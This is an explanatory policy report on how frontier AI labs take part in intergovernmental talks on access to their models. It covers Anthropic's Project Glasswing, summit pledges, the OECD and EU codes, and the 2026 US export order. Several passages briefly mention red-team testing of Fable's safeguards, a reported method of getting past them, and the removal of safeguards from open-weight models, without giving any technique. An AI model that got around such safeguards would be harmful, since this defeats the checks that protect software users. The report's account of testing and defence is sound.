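# AI Laboratories in Intergovernmental Talks on Access to AI Models, and What States Still Depend on Them For

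## What does it mean to open or close an AI model, and who can do it?

A handful of companies, called AI laboratories or labs, train the most capable AI models and mostly decide who may use them. Labs include OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, Google DeepMind, Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China. Since 2023 governments have been discussing common rules for the strongest models and have invited the labs into the talks. In June 2026 the heads of several labs met the leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, at their summit in Evian, France. By then access to models had become an issue between states, because the best models can find security holes in the software that banks, hospitals and power grids run on.

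This report covers how AI labs take part in making rules about access to their own products, and what governments still need from the labs after agreeing on those rules. Both depend on a few technical facts about what a lab holds and what it can hand over.

### Four ways a model can circulate

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) defines them as the parameters that determine how a model behaves. Training sets the weights, which takes a great deal of computing. Whoever has the weights and enough computers can run the model and train it further to change its behaviour. Everyone else can use the model only through someone who has both.

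A lab with a new frontier model (one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time) can keep it for its own staff. It can also offer hosted access, in which users send requests to servers that the lab owns or rents, and the weights stay on those servers. General hosted access is open to almost anyone who signs up, while a restricted release is open only to users whom the lab, a government or both have approved. Or the lab can publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter, which makes the model open-weight. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats these options as points on a spectrum, and there are mixed cases, but a small table can show the main differences in control.

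| Form of circulation | Who can cut off a user | Who can see what users do | Can the lab reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The lab | The lab, and outsiders it invites | Yes, it can widen access whenever it likes |
| Restricted release | The lab, or a government with legal power over it | The lab, within the data terms it agrees with users | Yes, one user at a time or all at once |
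| General hosted access | The lab, or a government with legal power over it | The lab, within the same limits | Yes, though many users may by then rely on the model |
| Open weights | Nobody, for copies people run themselves | Only whoever runs the copy | No |

The third column simplifies what happens in practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research by an international group of experts, monitoring users can help a developer cut off malicious ones, but some misuse is hard to detect, and enforcement can also hinder useful safety research. What a lab sees also depends on its contracts. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default so that it can check for misuse, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Some customers have exemptions under which Anthropic keeps nothing, and it is preparing a system to run automated checks on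 their data within their own infrastructure.

Cloud companies also affect access, since many customers reach a model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic normally requires human review of automated safety flags in its programme for security professionals, but in October 2026 Amazon's Bedrock service did not yet support such review. Anthropic therefore admitted only those Bedrock customers who already had a data-retention exemption, according to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

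A lab can offer both restricted and general access to the same weights. Anthropic offers one underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and as Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations. Fable has safeguards that block or limit work in risky parts of cybersecurity and biology. A lab can therefore close a model to a person by refusing an account, or to a kind of request by filtering inputs and outputs, and it can change either restriction the next day.

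A developer that publishes a model's weights gives all of that up. People can copy the file indefinitely and, with modest effort, train the safeguards out of it. Özcan and colleagues point out that a licence forbidding certain uses may do little to prevent them. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used the models anyway. A company that hosts a published model can still cut off its own customers, but they can then download the model and run it themselves if they have the computers.

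### Project Glasswing: how one company drew up a list

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model shows how much a lab can decide by itself. The company's *System Card* (2026), its published report on the model and its tests, says that staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to give some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. In testing, Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This ability can be used to repair software or to attack it. Anthropic gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, but made the release decision itself. It decided against general release, although a footnote in the system card says that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rulebook for dangerous capabilities, did not require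 this. The company did not cite a legal duty either.

On 7 April Anthropic announced a restricted release under the name Project Glasswing. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) page lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic. Three run large cloud services (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), two design chips (Nvidia and Broadcom), and three sell network equipment or security software (Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco). The others are Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them in the announcement.

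The partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits across the programme, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. They reached the model through Anthropic's own service or the three large cloud companies, so they never received its weights. Automatic detectors checked for three categories of use: clearly prohibited uses, such as writing computer worms; high-risk work with some honest purposes, such as developing exploits; and ordinary tasks with some potential for harm, such as looking for vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not block the exchanges they flagged, because it reasoned that with so few users, all vetted, blocking would only hamper defenders. It planned to block more in models for the general public.

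The terms at first required partners to keep their findings inside the programme. Anthropic said the partners themselves had wanted confidentiality because they feared exposing sensitive findings or becoming targets. Critics, including members of the US Congress, objected that smaller organisations outside the programme would be the last to hear of flaws in software they also used. In May the company changed the rule to let partners share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public, provided they followed the usual practice of allowing time for repairs (Quartz, 2026). Until then, a private contract had governed whether a participating bank could tell its regulator what it had found using the model.

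As the list grew, the US government took an interest in who was on it. Around the end of April, Anthropic proposed admitting some 70 more organisations, for a total of about 120. The White House opposed this on security grounds, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials reportedly also doubted that the company had enough computing capacity. Anthropic replied that capacity was not a constraint and that it was in "collaborative conversations with the government on bringing additional parties in", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). By 22 May there were still only about 50 partners, who together with Anthropic had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. In its *Project Glasswing* update (2026) that day, Anthropic said it would work with the US and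 allied governments on admitting more partners.

On 2 June, Anthropic admitted about 150 new organisations to Project Glasswing, roughly twice the number to which the White House had reportedly objected a month earlier. They were in more than 15 countries, and more of them worked in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware than before. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of these partners' code could be catastrophic, and the company estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. The company mentioned several weeks of close collaboration with the US government, among others, but did not explain why the earlier objection no longer stood. It again did not name the organisations, but 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial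 Times, reported that Samsung and NATO were among them.

Those who wanted access had to persuade the company. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic behind the scenes, and OpenAI was by then vetting security researchers for a less guarded version of its GPT-5.5 model. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that even the European Union, which has a binding law on AI, negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June. The EU lost that access days later, when a US order against foreign use led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone.

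No intergovernmental rule specified which countries' hospitals or water companies Anthropic should admit. G7 leaders discussed the idea of "trusted partners", countries or companies that could use restricted US models, at Evian in mid-June. Those talks came after the order and about two weeks after the list had spread across more than 15 countries, according to the Reuters report *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* in The Jerusalem Post.

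Since then Anthropic has turned the list into a standing system. In August it began to offer the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and give the customer only a suggested fix or an alert. The company considers the risk much lower because the customer cannot put other requests to the model. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers of direct access for security professionals. Glasswing members move to the highest tier, Specialized Access, without a new review for current models. Anthropic reviews every new applicant for that tier together with the US government.

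Anthropic's grounds for refusing access are similar to those of an export licensing office: the legal environment in which an applicant operates, the risk that somebody could divert the capability, and the risk that a third party could compel access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and it may review, narrow or withdraw any access it grants. In April, the company picked its partners while holding discussions with US officials. By October, the US government had a regular role in choosing the most trusted users. The published terms give no other government a comparable role.

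### What the G7, G20, OECD and UN can do

Four international bodies often come up in talks on access to AI, and none of them can order a lab to give a user access or to deny it. The G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the EU also taking part) has no founding treaty and no power to make law. Its leaders agree on statements, and each government decides whether to act on them. The G20 works the same way but also includes China, India and Brazil, among others, which gives it more reach but makes agreement harder. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, was founded by treaty, and its council can take decisions that bind members, but it adopted its 2019 AI principles as a recommendation, without legal force. UN General Assembly resolutions on AI are also recommendations. The Security Council can bind every member state, but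 the United States and China, home to most of the leading labs, each have a veto there. States can also negotiate a treaty through the UN, and it would bind those that ratify it.

These bodies can still agree on common terms, compare evidence and set expectations that national laws later take up. A government that has signed a statement may also find it awkward to ignore. But signing is optional. Özcan and colleagues report that 64 signatories endorsed the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Özcan and colleagues also found no international consensus on how to govern open-weight models.

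States then carry out a text through their own laws, or firms do so through voluntary commitments. The G7's reporting framework for AI developers is voluntary. Companies use it to describe how they manage risks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that their reports vary substantially. Binding duties come chiefly from the EU's AI Act and from national or state laws, such as California's transparency law for frontier developers.

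Monitoring a hosted model, sharing information about its risks and building an emergency "kill switch" into it all require the cooperation of the company that runs it, or a government able to compel that company. A Chatham House article includes these among the measures it lists, and calls a minimum level of global governance "a non-starter without the US and its powerful AI companies". That claim is more persuasive about these measures than about everything a group of countries might do, where it is too strong. The same article urges middle powers to cooperate without waiting for Washington.

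## By what routes do laboratories take part in talks between governments?

None of these bodies can order a lab to do anything, so governments that want something from the labs have had to include them in the talks. Since 2023 they have done so in roughly six ways. How much say a lab gets depends on who invites it, who writes the text, who signs it and whether anyone checks compliance afterwards.

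### Pledges signed at summits

The oldest of these routes is a pledge that companies make at a summit hosted by a government. Britain held the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where four developers agreed to let government testers examine their systems before release. In May 2024 Britain and South Korea hosted the next one, the Seoul summit, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Mistral, Cohere, Zhipu.ai of China, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates among the signatories, along with the large US firms. By February 2025 the British government had added more organisations to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

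The two host governments announced the text, but the companies made the promises in it. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining how it measures severe risks and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. Every company sets its own thresholds, so two signatories can both keep their promises while accepting quite different risks. The commitments do not oblige anyone to give a particular country access to a model.

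No public body has the job of checking whether signatories comply. In April 2024, before the Seoul summit, Politico found that three of the four developers from Bletchley had not yet given the British institute the early access they had agreed to, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). When Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Many companies did later produce the safety frameworks they had promised. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted twelve that published or updated one in 2025. This is decent evidence that firms will write a framework, but little evidence of whether they would hold back a profitable model because of it.

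India used the same method in February 2026 at its AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, with much milder promises. The electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments and called them a "significant outcome" of the summit (The Free Press Journal, *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'*, 2026). *The Big Picture* (2026), by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the companies, along with the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. The companies promised to improve testing across languages and cultures and, by the next summit, due in Geneva in 2027, to publish anonymised, aggregated figures on how people use their systems. The Asia Group expected them to report progress through existing channels such as the G7's reporting framework.

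*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, adopted the non-binding declaration. Companies endorsed a separate document, and neither text gave governments any claim on a model. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told the summit that every government and hospital running AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button", but the companies' commitments do not mention such access.

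Nolan also quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, who complained that participants had talked in the corridors about dangers from child safety to loss of control but left them out of the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more forgiving, and hoped the commitments would start a process leading to binding agreements. India was courting investment from some of the same companies that week. OpenAI agreed to be the first customer of a new Tata data centre business, and Anthropic announced an office in Bengaluru. That can't have made it easier to press them for demanding promises, though Russell's hope doesn't depend on what any one host can get from them.

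The best measurement of how firms treat such pledges concerns a national set, the eight voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scores 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The method can't distinguish a company that broke a promise from one that kept it without saying so publicly. This is a particular problem for security, where firms have reasons to disclose little. An outside government reading the same public documents has the same difficulty.

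### Reporting under a G7 code

In the Hiroshima AI Process, companies report on themselves under a code that governments wrote, using questions that companies helped to design. The G7 launched the process under Japan's presidency in 2023 and produced a code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The following year, G7 governments asked the OECD for a way to see who was following the code. A G7 working group oversaw the first draft of a reporting framework, with input from businesses, academics and civil society. The OECD then tested the draft with 20 organisations from 10 countries between July and September 2024, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*.

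The OECD's reporting framework for the G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct opened in February 2025. A company takes part by filling in a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists the topics as risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, the labelling of AI-made content, safety research, and the advancement of human and global interests. Companies do not hand over models or raw test data, and the OECD tells them to leave out anything confidential.

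By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from the 2025 round and 35 from 2026. Sixteen organisations reported in both years, so about 44 have taken part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft filed both times, and Cohere joined in 2026. Most of the others are not labs, including a Korean preparatory school and RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris. The published reports include none from a Chinese lab, Meta or xAI.

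In the first round of reporting, the Japanese company ABEJA wrote 10 pages and Amazon wrote 23 (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). The OECD (2025) found in the early submissions that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and AI tools that help people understand a model's behaviour. According to its summary, *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management*, approaches to identifying risks were as diverse as the risks themselves. This variety makes it hard to tell from the reports which of two companies is more careful.

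In May 2026 the OECD released a second version with a simpler form, aimed partly at smaller firms, that has different questions for developers and users of models. Much of the new questionnaire is tick-boxes, which should make answers easier to compare but less detailed. The most useful passages in a lab's report are probably the ones that don't fit in a tick-box. Bogen and colleagues had recommended a less drastic change, a stable core with modules that the OECD could update, according to a summary by the Mexican university group Observatorio Global UDLAP. They also wanted the OECD to admit organisations from more countries.

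Nobody checks the answers. The OECD states that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" a report before publishing it, and that listing a report does not certify compliance with the code. Its public list does show which companies have filed. At the May launch, the OECD (2026) named some 55 organisations that had pledged to report under the new version and encouraged them to do so by 1 September. At the end of November, about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the list. Amazon and Mistral had pledged but did not. Companies submit reports on a rolling basis, so both may still file, and the only consequence of missing the September date is being left out of the OECD's next analysis.

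### The EU code of practice

The EU also let companies help write a code, but it did so under an existing law. The AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. The European Commission's AI Office invited anyone with a stake to take part, and nearly 1,000 participants did so, including model providers, copyright holders, academics and campaign groups. Independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote the drafts. Providers commented on the drafts like everybody else, but also had their own workshops with the chairs because they would have to carry out the measures.

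The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, after three drafts. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter concerns only the most capable models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed within weeks. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act.

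Meta gained less by refusing to sign the code than it would have by refusing at Seoul or New Delhi, because the Act's duties apply to every provider that places such a model on the EU market. A signatory can cite the code to show the Commission that it complies, while a company that has not signed must show this another way. The Commission can demand information from both. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab could influence the code's wording, perhaps considerably, and could decline to sign, but the Act would still apply to it. It could also keep a model out of Europe, since the code does not require it to sell there.

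An official EU body is responsible for checking how well signatories keep the EU code, and companies have to respond to it. No scorecard comparable to the one for the White House pledges has been published for the code.

### A seat at the UN

Companies have a less direct role in producing the text at the UN. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by resolution in August 2025, as a regular meeting for governments in which companies, academics and civil society can also take part. The first session took place in Geneva in July 2026. Companies can speak and submit contributions, as campaign groups and universities can, but they have no vote and there is no text for them to sign. Under the resolution, two co-chairs, both representing governments, summarise the discussion.

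There was pressure for something more concrete. Six months earlier, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) had argued in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* for a process both inclusive and directed at action. The first session shows why these aims are hard to combine. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the United States, home of most of the leading labs, took part at working level. Its representative, a senior adviser in the White House science office, talked about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The EU's representative wanted a credible and independent scientific baseline, and warned against a race to the bottom.

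The UN did add a source of advice outside the companies. A 40-member scientific panel, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report to the session. The panel warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but may no longer be able to act on it by the time it is clear. A lab knows what its new model can do before anyone else does, while a panel that reports once a year will usually be describing models that the labs have already replaced.

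The UN has the widest membership of any of these forums and gives companies the least formal say, which should appeal to anyone worried about corporate influence. But Chatham House expected US strategy to overshadow the UN meeting in Geneva, since most countries depend on some part of American technology and Washington prefers bilateral deals. Some of those deals include the developers themselves, so a lab with little say in Geneva may already be in smaller talks with the governments it most wants to reach.

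### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest text came from a private charity, with help from King Charles III. In September 2026 he invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland. *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico's report that about 30 guests would attend, and a royal official who said that the King would listen rather than give his views. The guests included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar, people from Anthropic and the British AI minister, according to *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026).

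The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, then ran talks on the wording through the autumn. It published the result, ten principles in five pages, at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. In *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the foundation says the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". Because the talks were confidential, outsiders cannot tell which company asked for which sentence, or what earlier drafts contained. The King mentioned "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", but did not say what about.

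Most of the principles are very general, for example that AI is an essential engine of human progress and that prudence at the frontier is common sense. A few are more specific, such as that the decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or freedom, must stay with a human, and that no person, company or country should gain unchecked power through AI. Each principle also comes with practical implications. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) gives the example that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most serious decisions about health, justice, education or security. The principle on unchecked power comes closest to the question of who controls access to models, but none of the published principles includes a procedure for settling that question.

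Press accounts disagree about whether anybody signed the principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. Ditchley's announcement names companies only as participants' affiliations, and Faisal reports that the text has no list of signatories. Ditchley's account seems safer to rely on. It quotes George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, as welcoming the principles, which commits OpenAI to less than signing them would.

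Thesis9 notes that no body checks whether companies live up to the principles, and sees their main value in giving journalists, regulators and campaigners something to quote back at the companies. Russell welcomed the principles but said that companies cannot go on acting as though they alone decide what happens. The Straits Times reported in *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) that Hassabis liked the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values.

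The Dumfries text is private, but it could still influence a public agreement. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, attended the reception, and Britain was about to take over the G20 presidency. Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a global AI deal for leaders to ratify in Manchester in November 2027, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). If British officials start from the Dumfries wording, the labs will have helped shape the first draft before most G20 governments have seen one. So far there is no sign that officials will do this, and Burnham's plan is separate from the King's.

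### An invitation to the leaders' table

Companies have long lobbied G7 summits from outside through the Business 7, a group that gives recommendations to the leaders. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, counts only two formal sessions between companies and the leaders in the G7's history, one at Deauville in 2011 and the other a lunch with AI executives at Evian in June 2026.

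At Deauville, President Nicolas Sarkozy had internet executives, including Eric Schmidt of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, address what was then the G8. They came from a large industry forum he had convened in Paris earlier that week. The leaders' declaration has a section on the internet, but governments wrote and adopted it, and the executives signed nothing. This precedent mainly shows that a host can have companies address heads of government without giving them any formal part in the decision.

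In 2026 the labs had models that states wanted to use and, after the US order of 12 June, could not be sure of getting, whereas Sarkozy's visitors had run services that states wanted to tax and regulate. Kirton, who directs research on the G7 at the University of Toronto, says that no G7 leader was an expert on AI and that Anthropic's Mythos model had shocked all of them. The executives therefore had knowledge to offer as well as products. The Policy Center for the New South's *Évian 2026* (2026) calls them "quasi-diplomatic players", which somewhat overstates the role of people attending a working lunch. The same paper notes that the summit created no formal institutional arrangements with the companies, and it raises questions about the legitimacy of the format.

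The host decides who comes, so this route favours companies that a host already regards as important. It also leaves the least evidence to check. Kirton's group scores how far G7 members keep their summit promises, and puts average compliance with the 2025 commitments on AI, quantum and digital technology at 91%. But those scores cover only governments, so they don't show whether an executive kept an assurance given to the leaders over lunch.

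### Consultation, signature and veto

A useful way to judge a lab's influence in talks between governments is to ask what happens if it refuses to agree. Governments that only consult a lab may be persuaded by it, but they can also ignore it. A signatory has more influence because hosts who want its signature must offer wording it will accept, though by signing it makes a commitment that others can hold it to. A lab has a veto in practice, even if no rule of procedure grants one, when the text would be worthless without its consent.

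| Route | Who settles the final text | If a lab says no |
|---|---|---|
| Summit pledges | Host governments and the companies that sign | The pledge does not cover it |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting | G7 governments, with the OECD | It files no report and pays no penalty |
| EU code of practice | Independent chairs, subject to the Commission's assessment | It must show another way of complying with the AI Act |
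| UN Global Dialogue | Co-chairs from two governments | Governments carry on without it |
| Dumfries House Principles | Ditchley, after confidential talks with participants | The text is less credible as common ground |
| Leaders' sessions | Governments | Leaders can still issue their statement |

The veto is clearest for summit pledges, because each company decides whether to sign, and a frontier safety pledge that most frontier labs had refused would be of little use. But the labs share this veto, so one company's absence does not stop the others from signing, as Nvidia's absence from the original 16 companies at Seoul shows. A lab that refuses alone may also damage its reputation. Use of the veto is hard to prove, since wording dropped during private talks leaves no public record. The New Delhi pledges were mild, which is consistent with a corporate veto, and equally with a host that wanted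 to talk about development and investment.

Governments can write a code, a UN resolution or a G7 statement without any company's agreement, but a lab can still refuse to carry it out. Whether that refusal is final depends on the law. The EU made signing its code optional but kept the underlying legal duties, so Meta was still bound by the Act when it rejected the code. The White House has set deadlines for outside evaluators under its voluntary accord of September 2026, but LaCasse reports that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses them.

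## What happened when the US government closed two models to foreigners?

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreigners from using its two newest models, and by midnight the company had switched them off for everyone. The order relied on export-control law, which requires companies to get a government licence before sending certain items or technology to a foreign country or person. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

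### From a voluntary framework to a ban

Ten days earlier President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to set up a way to examine the strongest models. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Officials would also design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer that joined could ask whether its model was covered, and could give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company. It could then work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model early. The administration had considered a 90-day access period but shortened it after industry objected.

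The order also disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. However, this disclaimer applied only to the section about the framework, and another clause preserved every power that agencies already had by law, including export control.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like their later versions, the two shared one underlying model, with strong safeguards in the public Fable and fewer in Mythos, which went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Before the launch, the US government, private testers and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, tried to get past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), they spent thousands of hours in total and found no method that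 defeated all the safeguards.

After the government learned of a reported way around the models' safeguards, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, on Friday 12 June at 5:21 pm Washington time. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its older models running.

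The government reopened the models in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter, which also exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Every organisation on the list was American, according to Chatham House. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned to users around the world the next day. Anthropic was still discussing with officials when to restore Mythos to Glasswing's foreign partners.

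Fable returned with a new classifier, an automatic filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company trained it in close collaboration with the government. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. In the same post, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, with staff and computing power to help test them. It also promised to report serious new ways past the safeguards quickly and to share its reports on attackers before publishing them. Anthropic described these promises as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. Outsiders can't easily tell which of them, if any, were conditions for restoring access to the models.

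### A request to OpenAI

While Fable was still offline, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

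OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June, the day it had planned to open the model to everyone, it began a limited preview instead. Quartz (2026) reports that access was to go to 20 partners, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access customer by customer. According to Cybersecurity Dive, OpenAI publicly objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others.

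The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the Commerce Department, then ran more tests. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. A White House official rejected the phrase "green light". "No such permission is required or granted", the official said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that decisions about releases rest entirely with the companies.

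The request delayed OpenAI's wide release by about two weeks, and the order kept Fable offline for about two and a half weeks. The order was still much more disruptive, because Anthropic's customers had already started building on Fable. OpenAI could legally have refused the request and released GPT-5.6 anyway, whereas Anthropic would have broken the law by keeping Fable open to foreigners without a licence, provided the order was lawful.

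### Does answering a prompt export anything?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers US export controls on technology with both civilian and military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Normally, BIS publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters check whether their products are on it. The list had no ready category for Fable and Mythos because the administration had rescinded a 2025 control on model weights.

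BIS therefore used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for some kind of transaction. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually requires. The Commerce Department has sent them fairly regularly to stop American firms selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A public rule often follows. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world, a breadth that was unprecedented according to Just Security.

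A licence requirement of this kind applies only to exports. The letter covered both sending the models out of the United States and releasing them to a foreign national inside the country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". If a company in California shows controlled technology to a German engineer who works there on a temporary visa, the law treats the company as having exported the technology to Germany.

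Someone who uses a hosted model may not receive any technology in this sense. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, begins the argument against the government with BIS's earlier positions. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and that even seeing an item briefly may not be one. It has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The rules on deemed exports also leave out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it.

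The government's best argument concerns the model's answers rather than the model itself. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, points out that the regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which include tools for cyberattacks. If Fable gave somebody abroad instructions for building such a tool, the instructions could themselves be controlled technology, and the user would clearly have received them. This would avoid the dispute over whether a prompt releases the model.

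The government could also point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another. Anthropic has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign labs have extracted capabilities from its models this way, which makes it awkward for the company to claim that users get no part of the model itself. *Harvard Law Review* responds with the comparison to object code, arguing that if the chance that somebody might laboriously reconstruct a program doesn't make sharing it an export, the chance of distillation should not make a chat with Fable one either.

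Both of the government's arguments are hard to reconcile with the letter Lutnick sent, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The letter restricted the two models by name and did not identify any dangerous kind of answer. The department cited as its authority a rule about military-intelligence uses in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, which is an odd basis for a ban that also covered Canadians. It also cited a power to put interim controls on emerging technology, which fits a new AI model better but doesn't settle whether using one remotely is an export.

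In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein infers from this that existing law did not clearly cover such use. The bill is decent evidence for that, though legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about powers they believe an agency already has.

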